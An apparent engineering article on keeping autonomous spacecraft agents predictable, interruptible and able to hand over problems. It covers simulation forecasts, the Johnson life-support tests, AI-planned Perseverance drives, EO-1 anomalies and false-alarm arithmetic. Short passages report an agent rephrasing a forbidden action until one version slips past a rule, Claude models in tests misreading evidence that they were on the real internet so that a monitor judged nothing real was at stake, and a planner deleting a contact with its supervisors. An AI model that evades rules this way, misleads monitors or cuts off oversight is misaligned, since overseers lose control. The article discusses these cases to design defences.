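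Before each contact, the team would use four tools to state what it wants. In the first, scientists enter goals, including conditional ones such as "watch this spot and take close-ups if a plume appears". The second defines success, such as observing ten plumes. The third records uncertainties, such as the chance that the camera fails or how long an activity takes. The fourth shows how the tasks depend on one another. A new specialist, the autonomy engineer, oversees how the tasks fit together.

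A simulator then forecasts the results. It picks a random value for everything that might vary, runs a simulated probe with the same planning software, and records what happens. After thousands of runs, the display groups similar results and lists the most likely group first. Arrows show how a new goal would change the chances of meeting the other goals. If the team dislikes the forecast, it changes the goals and runs the simulator again.

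The grouping matters because an average can hide what the agent will do. Suppose that in 7,000 of 10,000 simulated flybys the probe finds no plume and ends with its battery at 70% to 75%. In the other 3,000 it finds one, takes extra pictures and ends at 45% to 50%. The average is 65%, a level that none of the runs produced. If the real probe then reports no plume and a battery at 60%, an alarm set for the whole range, 45% to 75%, would not go off. An operator who looks only at the runs without a plume can see that the charge is at least 10 percentage points lower than in any of them.

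Vaquero, Rossi and colleagues (2022) describe tools for this kind of filtering in *A Knowledge Engineering Framework for Mission Operations of Increasingly Autonomous Spacecraft*. After each contact, operators have to find out what the agent decided, why, and what state the probe and its surroundings are in. The tools place the telemetry next to the matching forecasts and pick out any event that happened without being forecast, or was forecast but did not happen.

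The same paper adds a role for an engineer who approves every change to a spacecraft model and makes sure the owners of the other models update theirs. This is needed because the planner, the simulator and the diagnostic tools each use their own models, which can become inconsistent. Such an engineer might have caught the mismatched asteroid file.

### When nothing happens

The agent's decisions can also hide an anomaly. If the probe reports no plume, there may be none, or someone may have set the detector's threshold too high. The link to Earth is too slow for the probe to send every picture for checking. Castano and colleagues propose software that weighs such explanations against each other over many observations.

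With invented numbers, the calculation might go like this. A plume is visible on 30% of passes, and a working detector catches 90% of visible plumes. There is a 2% chance that the threshold is too high for the detector to catch anything. A working detector then reports nothing on 73% of passes (1 − 0.3 × 0.9), and the chance that it reports nothing ten times in a row is 0.73¹⁰, or about 4.3%. A detector with the wrong threshold would always report nothing. After ten passes without a plume, the chance of a wrong threshold is:

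0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.043) = 0.32

The chance has risen from 2% to 32%, which is high enough to justify sending a few pictures to Earth. But the result depends heavily on how common plumes are. If they are visible on only 5% of passes, the same ten reports raise the chance to just 3%. The team has to see such assumptions beside the result, particularly on a first visit to a little-known place.

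### Six people try the tools

Castano and colleagues tested their design on six people over three days. Four worked on JPL flight projects as a scientist, an instrument engineer, a mission planner and a data manager. The other two belonged to the research team and already knew the scenario. The tools were mock-ups, and a facilitator clicked through them on request.

On the first day, the participants learned that the probe had seen an unexpected plume, and they planned a second look if the plume was still active. On the second day, they studied detailed forecasts and approved the plan. On the third day, they received the results. The probe had photographed the new plume, but then its camera had reset, and it had captured only the less important of the older targets. The researchers had added the reset to see whether people would still trust the agent.

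The researchers recorded the discussions, collected written answers in journals, and sorted both into themes. They did not count errors, measure time, or compare the tools with existing ones. They report that participants generally completed their tasks and used the summary of outcomes to find cases close to a power or time limit.

The forecasts changed how people argued. The first, rough forecast suggested that the probe could not make all the observations the scientists wanted. The detailed one, based on 10,000 simulated cases, put the chance that it could at 2%. One scientist complained that a team might spend a month choosing between targets before learning how low the chance was, with "a lot of arguments and drama for nothing". The researchers concluded that teams should see some of the detailed results earlier.

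In another case, adding a new observation cut the chance of an existing one from almost 100% to 70%. The scientist who wanted the existing observation felt it had been compromised, even though it would still probably happen. The group then discussed compromises that did not rely on the agent. A forecast can evidently make people less willing to let an agent choose, because it shows each of them how likely they are to lose an observation they want.

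Testing with mock-ups was useful for improving the design, but it provides little evidence about predictability. Nobody could check whether the forecasts were accurate, and participants did not have to pick out a real fault from among many valid outcomes, which is the hard part of anomaly response. In 2022 Vaquero and colleagues were still building the tools and planning further user studies. JPL had scheduled the project to run until fiscal year 2023.

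### Why a language model can change course abruptly

Conventional planners can also react strongly to a small change. In the earlier example with 500 watt-hours, the heating, the full test and the transmission together need 530 watt-hours. A simple agent does all three if it has 530, but with 529 it drops the transmission, and the engineers get no data. However, an engineer can calculate this threshold before the flight, as the Remote Agent team did with its 25 moments.

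Nobody can list the thresholds of a large language model in this way. The model writes its answer piece by piece, assigning a probability to each possible next piece. Suppose an alert leads it to assign 51% to "isolate" and 49% to "wait". If someone rewords the alert from "pressure low in tank 2" to "tank 2 pressure is low", the two probabilities may swap, and the rest of the answer depends on which word is selected. Designers can make the software always take the most likely piece. This makes the agent more likely to give the same answer when its input is identical, but in flight the times and measurements always differ.

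Bellay, Balint and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents*, trace the instability to the models' sensitivity to context, which comes from learning from huge amounts of text. This sensitivity helps the models deal with situations they have not met before, but it also means that a detail that should not matter can change the result. The way an action is described can change the result too. A model that refuses to "vent the module" might agree to "equalize the module's pressure with the outside".

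An agent adds to the problem by reading its own output. Bellay and colleagues point out that an agent may correctly reject a forbidden action, then rephrase it several times until one version gets past the rule. If each new version had a 2% chance of slipping through, and the chances were independent, 50 attempts would succeed with a probability of:

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ = 0.64

Long tasks are also a risk because earlier instructions can lose their influence as the text grows, and a two-week anomaly produces a great deal of text.

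The paper recommends giving data-heavy work to separate agents so that the main agent keeps track of its instructions. It also recommends restricting inputs and outputs to a small formal language that other software can check, and having the agent work through a plan's consequences before acting on it and record the plan in a form that people can audit.

This argument comes without measurements of how often such jumps happen or how well the remedies work, and models have improved since it was written. A team can measure its own agent's instability by describing the same situation in many ways and comparing the responses. I would trust the agent's review of its own plan least, because a model that has misread an alert may misread the consequences in the same way, while a separate simulator does not share that misreading.

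### Two drives on Mars

JPL used such a simulator in December 2025, when a generative model planned two drives for the Perseverance rover. NASA describes them as the first drives on another world planned by AI. Rover planners normally study the terrain and mark a route with waypoints, usually no more than 100 meters apart. For these drives, Anthropic's model Claude instead used orbital images and slope data to identify bedrock, boulders and sand ripples and lay out a continuous path.

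According to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, Claude built the route from ten-meter segments, critiqued and revised its own work, and wrote the commands in the rover's command language. Before sending anything to Mars, JPL's engineers ran the commands through a virtual copy of the rover and checked more than 500,000 telemetry variables, partly to make sure the commands would work with the rover's flight software.

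The engineers also reviewed the route themselves, using ground-level images that the model had not received. These showed the sand ripples on both sides of a narrow corridor more clearly, so the engineers divided that part of the route more finely. According to NASA's summary, the AI created the route without input from human route planners. If Anthropic's account is right, this is true only of the draft.

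Perseverance drove 210 meters on December 8 and 246 meters on December 10. Between waypoints it steered with its own navigation software, which has done most of the rover's driving so far. *Learning to Drive on Mars* (2026) explains that this software builds a map from stereo images and uses the shape of the terrain to find a safe path. It can fail to detect ground that looks passable but makes the wheels slip.

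These drives were quite predictable even though a language model planned them. Any instability in the model affected only drafts on Earth. By the time the commands left for Mars, the operators knew every waypoint, and the rover could choose only how to get from one to the next. Two successful drives are too few to show how often the model would plan a bad route, and neither account compares its routes with human-planned routes over the same ground. The engineers estimate that the method will halve planning time, but it still works only when there is time for a review on Earth.

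### What predictability costs

| Approach | What the team can foresee | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed procedure | The exact command, once the trigger occurs | Any response that its authors did not write |
| Bounded choice | The permitted actions and the limits | Good solutions outside the bounds |
| Simulation before action | A range of outcomes | Time, and accuracy wherever the model is wrong |

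A fixed procedure is best when a response is needed within seconds and the same one is nearly always right. The automatic shutdown of the Space Station's cooling pump in 2013 followed a fixed procedure and so was predictable, but it left the rest of the response to people.

Bounded choice keeps more flexibility. Perseverance's On Board Planner, for example, decides when activities run, but only within windows the team has set. But even a short list of permitted actions allows many sequences. An agent that may use four procedures, each at most once and in any order, can produce 65 sequences, counting the one in which it does nothing. With ten procedures, the number is nearly 10 million. Nobody can review them all, and some may do harm even though each step is harmless on its own. Limits should therefore apply to results, such as the battery's charge or the temperature of a thermal loop, as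 well as to single commands.

Simulation can catch harmful combinations before they happen, if there is time to run it. Remote Agent took up to 90 minutes just to make a plan. Computers are much faster now, but thousands of detailed simulations may still take too long in an emergency.

Worse, during an anomaly the simulator probably represents the broken part as healthy. In the cooling failure, a simulator that assumed a working valve would have wrongly predicted that bypassing the cooling would warm the loop. An agent should therefore simulate an action under each explanation of the anomaly the team has not ruled out. If the action is safe under all of them, the agent can take it within its authority. If it is safe only with a working valve, the agent should ask first or choose another action.

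A team can also make the agent more predictable for a short time by restricting what it may do. For example, engineers measuring the heater's current can forbid the agent to switch anything on that circuit from 13:30 to 14:30. They may lose one run of an instrument, but without the restriction they may have to repeat the test the next day. Like temporary priorities, such restrictions should expire automatically.

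### Sample requirements (author's own)

The numbers are illustrative.

1. Before each of 50 simulated days, a ground copy of the agent with the same software and input files shall forecast the battery's charge at the end of the day as a range no wider than 20 percentage points for each group of outcomes. On at least 45 days, the result shall fall within the range for the events that occurred.
2. Testers shall describe each of 100 simulated anomalies to the agent in 10 ways that differ only in wording and order. In at least 95 of the anomalies, the agent shall choose the same action all 10 times. In the others, it shall choose only reversible actions or ask a person.
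3. Software separate from the agent shall enforce every limit. It shall block all of 1,000 forbidden commands, including 200 sequences whose steps are harmless singly. When testers freeze the agent during 20 timed activities, such as an engine burn, it shall end each activity within 1 minute of its time limit.

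## Interrupting the agent and working beside it

When people need an hour to take measurements, forbidding the agent to switch one circuit is enough. Repairs are harder to arrange because people and the agent may need the same pumps, valves and sensors for hours or days. Switching the agent off to keep it from interfering is often a mistake.

An agent that is switched off stops monitoring the equipment, including the parts nobody is working on. Restarting it is also difficult, because its record of the equipment dates from the shutdown, people have moved valves since then, and some of its tasks are half finished. Schreckenghost and colleagues, who ran agents for months at Johnson Space Center, advise against switching an agent off just to avoid conflicts, because this complicates the return to full autonomy.

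### Smaller interventions

| Intervention | What the agent still does | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|
| Pause one task | All its other tasks | The task would disturb a test |
| Restrict one subsystem | Runs the other subsystems and monitors this one | People are working on the subsystem |
| Observe only | Monitors everything, raises alarms, proposes actions | The team doubts the agent's decisions but trusts its monitoring |
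| Override one command | Everything else | One action is wrong and the team knows the right one |
| Switch off | Nothing | The agent itself is doing harm and nothing smaller stops it |

The team should choose the smallest intervention that covers every way the agent could interfere. For example, when someone is replacing a pump, pausing the task that normally runs it is not enough if the agent may also start the pump to clear a clog. In that case, the team should restrict the whole subsystem.

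An override can fail for a similar reason. If a controller opens a valve that must be closed for the agent to meet its goal, the agent may close it again a minute later. The override should therefore also pause every task that uses the valve until the controller lifts the override.

Having the agent observe without acting can help the team decide when to trust it again. After a software change, for example, they can compare the agent's proposals with their own decisions for a day before letting it act.

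Switching the agent off is right when its own software is faulty, for instance if it keeps sending commands during a pause. On Deep Space 1, a single command could shut out Remote Agent. Before using such a command, the team has to know who or what will watch the equipment instead.

Some tasks are unsafe to stop halfway. *Intelligent Control of A Water Recovery System* (Bonasso, Kortenkamp and Thronesbery, 2003) describes the procedure that began a purge of one water treatment unit at Johnson. The software started the feed pump, stopped a second pump, turned an outlet valve to "reject" to relieve pressure, turned another valve to "purge", and then turned the outlet valve to the tank. If the software had frozen after the third step, the feed pump would have kept running with the outlet set to "reject". Operators therefore need two commands, "stop now" and "stop at the next safe point", and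 designers have to mark the safe points in each procedure.

At Mars, a command from Earth may arrive 40 minutes after a problem begins, so the crew should be able to pause the agent immediately. Ground controllers can attach a condition to a command, such as "pause when the tank is full", so that it still makes sense when it arrives.

### Two long tests at Johnson Space Center

The gas-transfer agent's 74-day test ran from October 6 to December 19, 1997. The test used enough wheat to supply oxygen for one of the four crew members. Schreckenghost and colleagues report that in earlier tests, engineers staffed the console for two eight-hour shifts a day, or at least 112 hours a week. The new agent required six to eight hours of routine support a week, mainly for calibrating sensors and archiving data.

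Each incineration took another six hours, and each harvest and replanting another three. With an incineration every four days and a harvest about every 20, a typical week needed up to:

8 + (6 × 7/4) + (3 × 7/20) = about 20 hours

This is still less than a fifth of the earlier workload, although the tests differed in other ways and the agent's developers supplied the figures.

The water-recovery agent ran from January 2001 to April 2002. It managed more than 200 sensors, pumps, valves and other devices in four subsystems that turned wastewater into drinking water. Over 12 months of the test, the software ran 98.75% of the time, with about four and a half days of downtime. But the agent was less independent than this uptime suggests. Bonasso and colleagues note that the engineers running the test provided most of the top-level control themselves.

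People intervened in both tests when microbes clogged tubes, wheat died from losing nutrients, and computers and networks failed. Engineers also suspended automatic control to try better control strategies by hand. They could suspend anything from a single procedure to a whole subsystem. They blocked carbon dioxide injection while people were in the plant chamber. The software kept monitoring during manual control, so it could still detect dangerous conditions and track changes that its sensors could measure.

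The tests are good evidence that an agent can run for months alongside people who sometimes take over. They are weaker evidence about interruption, because the published accounts do not give the number of interruptions or of the errors that followed them. Schreckenghost and colleagues warn that people who rarely intervene may lose their anomaly response skills. A team can use planned maintenance to practice taking control and giving it back.

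### How the three layers made this possible

Both agents used the three-layer design outlined earlier, called 3T. In the gas-transfer test, the bottom layer kept the plant chamber's gases near their targets, the sequencer reconfigured the equipment, and the planner scheduled incinerations and harvests so that there was enough oxygen stored for each incineration.

The water system's procedure for turning a valve shows how the lower layers worked together:

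1. The sequencer checks the valve's position. If the valve is already where it should be, the procedure ends.
2. Otherwise, the sequencer activates a small program in the bottom layer that sends the signal to turn the valve.
3. The bottom layer watches the position sensors and reports when they match the command.
4. If they do not match before a time limit, the procedure fails and the sequencer looks for another method.

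This follows a principle the designers call "cognizant failure", which means that each layer must detect its own failures. The bottom layer signals the sequencer when a condition it was maintaining no longer holds. If the sequencer runs out of methods, it puts the equipment in a safe state.

The first step also makes interruptions safer because the procedure specifies the position the valve should reach. If a person has already turned the valve to that position by hand, the sequencer leaves it there. If the procedure instead specified "a quarter turn to the right", the sequencer would turn the valve again.

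The design also let engineers add or edit sequencer procedures while the sequencer was running, and change targets and warning limits while the software was online. Bonasso's *A Distributed 3T Control System to Manage Readiness Testing* describes a later use of 3T on a wastewater distiller, where people could take over part or all of the system.

### Calibrating an oxygen sensor

Routine maintenance can make a correctly working agent dangerous. To calibrate an oxygen sensor, a technician makes it give high readings while the air stays the same. Schreckenghost and colleagues point out that an agent still using the sensor would respond by removing oxygen the chamber needs.

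Suppose that the air contains 21% oxygen, the lower limit is 19.5%, and the agent's equipment can remove 1 percentage point every 20 minutes. The calibration takes 40 minutes, during which the sensor reads 25%. If the agent tries to correct this throughout, the oxygen falls to:

21 − 40/20 = 19%

It passes the lower limit after 30 minutes. No alarm sounds if the alarm uses the same sensor, which still reads 25%.

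Taking the sensor offline first prevents this without switching off the whole agent, which would stop the carbon dioxide supply that feeds the wheat. The agent then ignores the sensor's readings and controls the oxygen with a second sensor. If there is no second sensor, it stops removing oxygen and continues its other work.

Without a sensor, the agent can leave the oxygen alone only for so long. If the wheat adds 0.2 percentage points an hour and the upper limit is 23%, the team has:

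(23 − 21) / 0.2 = 10 hours

This is plenty for a 40-minute calibration. The same calculation, dividing the remaining margin by the fastest plausible rate of change, gives a time limit for pausing any task. In a crew cabin, where people use up oxygen, the lower limit would matter instead.

The order of steps also matters at the end. If the technician puts the sensor back online before the test gas has cleared, the agent will still make the mistake. The agent should wait until the reading is steady and plausible before using the sensor again.

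### Asking for control of the equipment

During an anomaly, several people may want to work on the equipment at once. DCI, the alert system described earlier, also had a command service to keep them from interfering with each other or the agent. *Augmenting Automated Control Software to Interact with Multiple Humans* (Martin, Schreckenghost and Bonasso, 2004) describes how it worked for four maintenance jobs on the water system.

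One job was to replace the membranes in the reverse-osmosis unit, which filters the water under high pressure. It went like this:

1. Request: the engineer asks her liaison agent, ARIEL, for permission to replace the membranes.
2. Scope: DCI looks up how the system must change for this job. The reverse-osmosis unit has to shut down, and the subsystems before and after it have to go into standby.
3. Conflict check: DCI compares the current states of eight valves and ten pumps with the states the job requires, and lists the differences. It also checks whether anyone already has permission to work on the same equipment. If so, it refuses the request and shows the engineer the conflicts.
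4. One commander: if nobody does, DCI reserves the equipment for her. Nobody else can get permission for any part of it until she finishes.
5. Preparation: if the engineer still wants to go ahead, DCI has the control agent set the valves and pumps. For anything that only a person can change, it asks her to do it and waits until she confirms, because hand-operated valves usually have no sensors. It then tells her that the system is ready.
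6. Release: when she has finished, she gives up control, and DCI returns the control agent to its former state.

In an emergency, a user can override a refusal. This may be necessary if a pipe is leaking and the person with permission is unreachable, but it is dangerous because she might have her hands in the equipment. A specification should require that she be alerted immediately and that the agent move nothing within the scope until both people have released it. Physical locks and shutoff switches are still necessary because software cannot reliably detect where her hands are.

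DCI reserved more equipment than it needed. A job that affected any part of a subsystem locked the whole subsystem, and a job that affected several subsystems or the flow between them locked the entire water system. An engineer replacing membranes would therefore block a colleague who wanted to calibrate the pressure sensors in the biological processor, even though both jobs required that processor to be in standby. Martin and colleagues report that this locking was no disadvantage for the few activities they considered. During a spacecraft anomaly, it could delay a test unrelated to the repair.

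The designers chose large locks because their models were too crude for small ones. They had no models of what people did during purely manual jobs, and two jobs could interfere even if they needed the same valve positions at the start. The conflict check also covered only hardware, so it could miss a conflict with the control software's settings. A team that wants smaller locks must first model each job in more detail.

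For one of the other jobs, clearing a buildup of microbes from the biological processor's tubes, an engineer had to turn off the automatic shutdowns that respond to abnormal pressure. During such work, the agent should keep measuring the pressure and sounding alarms, and someone has to be ready to stop the pumps by hand.

People may also forget to release the equipment at the end of a shift. Temporary restrictions for a measurement can expire automatically, but a lock that protects someone doing a repair should not, because the agent might start a pump while the person is still working on it. When the expected time runs out, the agent should ask the person, then the shift lead, whether the work is finished, and keep the lock in place while it waits. The shift handover report should list every lock and its new holder.

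### Resuming safely

Returning the agent to its former state, as DCI did, works for routine maintenance that leaves the equipment mostly unchanged. After days of anomaly response, the former state may be wrong because the team may have drained a tank, bypassed a valve, or found that a sensor the agent relied on is faulty.

The Johnson developers did not fully solve this problem. In *Supporting group interaction among humans and autonomous agents*, Schreckenghost, Martin and colleagues left tracking interrupted activities for future work. The following procedure is a design proposal that builds on their experience.

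Suppose an agent is moving 40 liters of water from tank 1 to tank 2, which can hold 50 liters and started with 5. The crew interrupt the agent after it has moved 25 liters, when tank 2 contains 30. During the pause, they add 10 liters to tank 2 by hand.

1. Save state. Before it pauses, the agent saves its goal (45 liters in tank 2), the step it has reached, any commands whose effects it has not confirmed, and the assumptions behind its plan.
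2. Record what people changed. The agent logs every change its sensors detect, in this case a rise from 30 to 40 liters. It asks about the equipment it cannot observe, for instance whether anyone closed a hand valve.
3. Recheck assumptions. The agent had assumed that nobody else would fill tank 2, which is no longer true. It also checks that its sensors are online and that its authority and priorities have not changed.
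4. Replan. If the agent simply continued, it would pump the remaining 15 liters and bring the tank to 55, which is 5 more than it can hold. Starting from the goal and the current level, it finds that only 5 more liters are necessary.
5. Confirm. The agent tells the responsible person, "Tank 2 now has 40 liters. I will add 5 instead of 15." After she approves, it runs the pump briefly and checks that the level rises before it continues.

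The last check may take several minutes. In the Johnson water system, a single pressure sensor monitored eight tubes, and the engineers expected to wait three to five minutes after a command to know whether a pump had responded. An agent that waited only a minute would declare a working pump broken and might interrupt the crew again unnecessarily.

Many conventional controllers also need a reset because they use the sum of past errors to decide how strongly to act. If such a controller keeps adding errors while a person holds a valve, it may move the valve to its limit when it regains control. It should clear the sum and start from the valve's current position. A language-model agent has a similar problem because the text it works from still contains readings from before the pause. The software around it should supply fresh readings and mark the old ones as outdated.

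The agent doesn't need to follow the full procedure after a two-minute pause in which nothing changed. It can check its assumptions automatically and resume with a short notice. It should wait for approval if someone changed the equipment, the new plan differs from the old one, or its next action is hard to undo.

### Eighteen aviation incidents and accidents

Aviation offers more evidence about what happens when people and automation act on the same machine. *How Automation Behaviors Helped and Hindered Abnormal Operations* (Rayo et al., 2025) reanalyzes 18 cases using "automation-centered process tracing". This method follows the automated systems' behavior through each event to show how mismatches arose and ended between what people and machines were doing and what the situation required. *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate* (Woods, 2025) summarizes the work.

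Several findings concern interference. Automated systems could counteract or overrule a crew's attempts to recover the aircraft. One system could also compensate for another's misbehavior until the aircraft reached an unusual state that was even harder to recover from. This resembles the agent that masks a leak by refilling the tank, except that the pilots then had to recover the aircraft.

Protective automation sometimes made matters worse. When it missed a failure, the crew took longer to find the cause or looked in the wrong place. False alerts led crews to take inappropriate actions. Connections between systems could spread faults and even make supposedly independent backups fail together.

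The crews also struggled to manage the automation's configuration (which systems were active and what each controlled). They could miss changes or be unsure who or what had authority over a function, which could lead to "bumpy, large, and late transfers of control". But the crews were also central to resolving the problems, which they did by reconfiguring the automation. This is a good argument for giving operators several ways to limit an agent and a display that always shows which limits are in force.

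The study's title refers to cases where automation helped, but all six findings in Woods's summary are about difficulties. The eighteen incidents and accidents are also not evidence of how often automation causes trouble, because they would not include flights on which it prevented a problem.

In an MIT thesis based on investigation reports from 2000 to 2024, however, Perez Gago (2025) found that pilots of newer aircraft tended to respond more appropriately to system failures, although this varied with the system that failed. Better automation may be one reason, but newer aircraft differ in other ways too. *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* proposes improving the display.

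This 2024 article uses aviation examples to argue that automation can lead to safety events even when it works as designed, if the crew do not understand what it is doing.

The findings about interference and hidden changes probably apply to spacecraft too, because these problems arise whenever several controllers share equipment. A spacecraft may have a management agent, fixed fault protection and a scheduling agent on the ground, each from a different team. Aviation has a similar problem. *Danger of interactions between uncoordinated automated systems* (Deneufchâtel, 2026) presents a warning from the Air and Space Academy that safety automation for aircraft and for air traffic control is growing in parallel, often without coordination.

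The aviation findings about time apply less well to spacecraft. Pilots sit at the controls and may have seconds to respond, while a spacecraft team may have days. Longer timescales bring problems that the aviation cases are unlikely to cover, such as a pause that lasts through nine shifts or an order that arrives 20 minutes late. Aviation evidence is therefore more useful for emergencies in which a crew must take over at once than for judging whether an agent can resume safely after a week.

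### Sample requirements (author's own)

The numbers are illustrative.

1. Testers shall pause one subsystem at 50 random moments with a single command. Each time, the agent shall reach a documented safe point within 1 minute and continue its work on the other subsystems. When testers then simulate a fault in the paused subsystem, the agent shall raise the alarm as quickly as in normal operation.
2. In 50 trials, testers shall change between two and five valve positions, tank levels or sensor settings during a pause, including at least one change that no sensor can detect. Before its first command, the agent shall list every detectable change, ask about the equipment it cannot observe, and obtain approval for its new plan.
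3. Testers shall send 100 pairs of requests to control overlapping equipment, with the two requests less than 1 second apart. The agent shall never grant both. In 20 further trials with an emergency override, it shall alert the first holder within 10 seconds and send no command to the shared equipment until both people have released it.

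## Handling problems outside the agent's competence

People can interrupt an agent only when they know something is wrong. When nobody is watching, or the agent's own actions keep the readings normal, the agent has to recognize the problem itself. It may spend hours on repairs that cannot work if it notices too late that its models, training or procedures do not cover the problem, but it will exhaust the people it calls if it suspects this too often.

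### Four kinds of exception

| Exception | How it shows | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| A known fault with no working remedy | The diagnosis fits the readings, but every listed repair has failed | Make the equipment safe, stop repeating repairs, hand over |
| A fault missing from the agent's models | No explanation the agent knows fits the readings well | Hold, gather evidence, ask |
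| Misleading sensors | Readings contradict each other or change in ways the equipment can't | Protect people as if the danger were real, then find an independent measurement |
| A failure of the agent itself | Missed heartbeats, late or repeated commands, actions outside the forecast | Nothing it decides alone: outside software blocks it, and people or fixed fault protection take over |

In the 2013 cooling failure, engineers diagnosed a stuck valve but had no working remedy for it. An agent in that position, which understands the fault but not how to repair it, can still keep the cooling loop stable and forecast temperatures while people develop a remedy.

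When a fault is missing from an agent's models, the agent's forecasts are unreliable, so it should make only the changes it can't avoid. If a tank is draining, waiting would let it empty, so the agent should take a reversible step it is already authorized to take.

A program that ranks explanations can hide such a fault. Suppose a cooling loop warms up although its pump is running at full speed. The agent knows three explanations, equally likely at first, and would expect this to happen 1%, 0.5% and 0.1% of the time under each. The ranking then gives the best one a probability of:

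1 / (1 + 0.5 + 0.1) = 0.625

A controller who reads "63% likely" will think the agent has a fairly good diagnosis, even though the event would have only a 1-in-100 chance of happening under the agent's best explanation. The agent should therefore report how well its best explanation fits the event and keep "unknown cause" on its list of possible causes.

If the agent itself fails, the crew have to manage without it. Space Station crews train for something similar. *Evolution of Hardware and Philosophy of Emergency Response Actions* (Tobias and McMillan, 2023) explains that during an air leak the crew can use a pressure gauge, a watch and printed charts to work out how long the air will last, because the computers may not be available.

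### Signs that something does not fit

Failed predictions are the most general sign that a problem is outside the agent's competence. The agent predicts the effect of each command before sending it, then compares the prediction with what happens. For example, the agent might predict that a heater will warm a tank by 2 °C in ten minutes, with a typical forecast error of 0.3 °C. If the tank warms by only 0.2 °C, the 1.8 °C shortfall is six times the typical error and almost certainly not noise.

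An agent should conclude that it has misunderstood a problem if a repair that normally works nine times in ten fails three times in a row. If the attempts are independent, the probability of this is 0.1³, or 1 in 1,000.

Staley and Scheutz, in *Evaluating Task-General Resilience Mechanisms in a Multi-Robot Team Task*, tested two simulated robots that repaired fuel tubes on a space station. They broke one robot's repair tool and gave the robot no sensor that could detect the fault. In one version, the robot kept trying to repair tubes. In the other, its software inferred after a few failures that it could no longer repair anything, and the robot switched to scanning for damage and reporting to its partner.

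Over 17 trials, the teams that switched roles repaired an average of 9.35 tubes before the station failed, compared with 7.58 for the teams that did not. Two healthy robots always repaired the maximum of 18, so switching recovered at most about a sixth of the loss. Switching did not require diagnosing why the repairs failed. But the designers had given the robot a second useful job, which an agent that runs a cooling loop may not have.

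Disagreement between models can reveal a fault that neither model describes. If the agent pumps 40 liters out of one tank and only 33 arrive in the next, there is a leak or a bad sensor, even if every reading is within its limits. But two models that share data or designers may also share a mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent models.

Assumptions can expire while all the readings look normal. In the nitrogen test described earlier, the agent assumed that nobody would need gas from the tank before 17:00. At 17:00 it should ask again or end the test. Each assumption therefore needs an expiry time or a condition that the software can check.

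An agent can also explain away such signs. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that in cybersecurity tests its Claude models, which had been told they were in a simulation, tended to disregard or misread evidence that they were on the real internet. One model's reasoning led a monitoring program to conclude that nothing real was at stake. The software that checks a spacecraft agent's assumptions should therefore look at telemetry rather than the agent's explanations.

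### Four anomalies on Earth Observing-1

NASA's satellite Earth Observing-1 provides flight experience with an agent whose picture of its spacecraft was sometimes wrong. The Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment, which began running on board in 2003, analyzed images and scheduled new observations of events such as floods and eruptions. Tran, Chien and colleagues, in *Safe Agents in Space*, describe its layers of protection:

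- The planner checked every request, whether from the ground or from the image analysis software, against the satellite's limits. It worked on a scale of tens of minutes.
- The executive worked on a scale of seconds. It checked the conditions for a command before sending it, then whether the command had arrived, and later whether it had worked.
- A software bridge carried the agent's commands to the flight software. Ground controllers could use it to block those commands or shut the agent down.
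- The satellite's own fault protection could reject a dangerous command from any source and put the satellite in a safe state.

Several layers often guarded against the same hazard. One camera, for example, could not stay on for more than 19 minutes. The operations team checked that an "off" command followed each "on" command soon enough, the planner scheduled the two as a pair, the executive ran a timer, and fault protection would shut off an instrument that had been on too long.

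The engineers looked for errors in the agent's models by comparing its commands with commands people had written for the same past observations. But they had no accurate test copy of the satellite, and their simulators contained several wrong assumptions. Modeling errors became the most common cause of anomalies in flight.

| Date | What went wrong | What the agent did | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
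| April 1, 2004 | A timing bug in the flight software made a successful image processing step look like a failure | Blocked the next step and deleted a later one | Proposed: check several records |
| July 15, 2004 | The model required the right radio voltage before switch-on, but the reading is valid only afterwards | Did not start sending images to Earth, and refused to erase them | Removed the condition |
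| January 31, 2005 | Operators had switched the radio on by hand for an unscheduled contact | Deleted the next scheduled contact, because its plan was to turn on a radio that was already on | Removed the rule |
| February 26, 2005 | A busy processor delayed the news that a camera cover had closed | Sent the "close" command again | Proposed: check two readings |

In all four cases the equipment worked, but the agent's information or model was wrong. The layers limited the damage. In July, the executive kept the images until it had confirmed that they had reached Earth, so the operators could start the transmission by hand without losing any. The second "close" command in February was harmless because the cover was already closed.

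In the more troubling January case, the planner resolved a conflict by deleting a ground contact, which was also its opportunity to report the conflict. By the time the operators switched the radio off again, the contact was so close to starting that the planner rated restoring it as too risky. The operators found out about the deletion when the contact did not begin as planned. An agent should not be able to cancel contacts with the people supervising it without their agreement.

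Removing a faulty condition stops its false alarms but also any true ones it would have raised. The team judged that removing the January rule posed no risk to the satellite. In the July case, checking the voltage just after switch-on might have kept some protection. Tran and colleagues describe selected anomalies and give no rate, so their account shows how layers can contain an agent's mistakes but not how reliably they do.

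The satellite also carried Livingstone 2, a diagnosis program, from the fall of 2004. It was not running during these anomalies. It modeled only the satellite, so it could not have detected a fault in the planner or the executive.

### Twenty-one false alarms for each real one

Any detector of rare problems will mostly raise false alarms unless it is extremely accurate. Suppose that 1 situation in 1,000 is truly novel to the agent, and that its detector catches 95% of novel situations but also flags 2% of familiar ones. In 100,000 situations:

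- 100 are novel, and the detector flags 95 of them
- 99,900 are familiar, and the detector flags 1,998 of them

95 / (95 + 1,998) = 0.045

Only about 4.5% of the alarms correctly flag a novel situation, with 21 false alarms for each correct one. Catching every novel situation would raise that share to just 4.8%. Reducing the share of familiar situations wrongly flagged from 2% to 0.2% would raise it to 32%.

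An agent that assesses 1,000 situations a day would call people about 21 times, and 20 of those calls would be false alarms. In University of Colorado Boulder's *In push to deep space, human-robot teaming will be key*, the researcher Steve McGuire estimates that an astronaut's time costs about $50,000 an hour. If each false alarm took five minutes of an astronaut's time, the 20 would cost about $83,000 a day.

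Calling people at every alarm makes sense only if one justified call prevents more harm than 21 needless interruptions cause. This is true of a possible air leak but not of an odd reading from a spare battery. For less dangerous problems, the agent should hold or take a reversible step, then run a second check before it calls anyone. If the second check is as accurate as the first and its errors are independent, the numbers become:

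- Real alarms: 95 × 0.95 = 90
- False alarms: 1,998 × 0.02 = 40

90 / (90 + 40) = 0.69

The agent now calls people little more than once a day, and 69% of those calls are correct. But it misses 10 of the 100 novel situations instead of 5. So when the second check finds nothing, the agent should keep watching and record the first alarm in the shift handover report.

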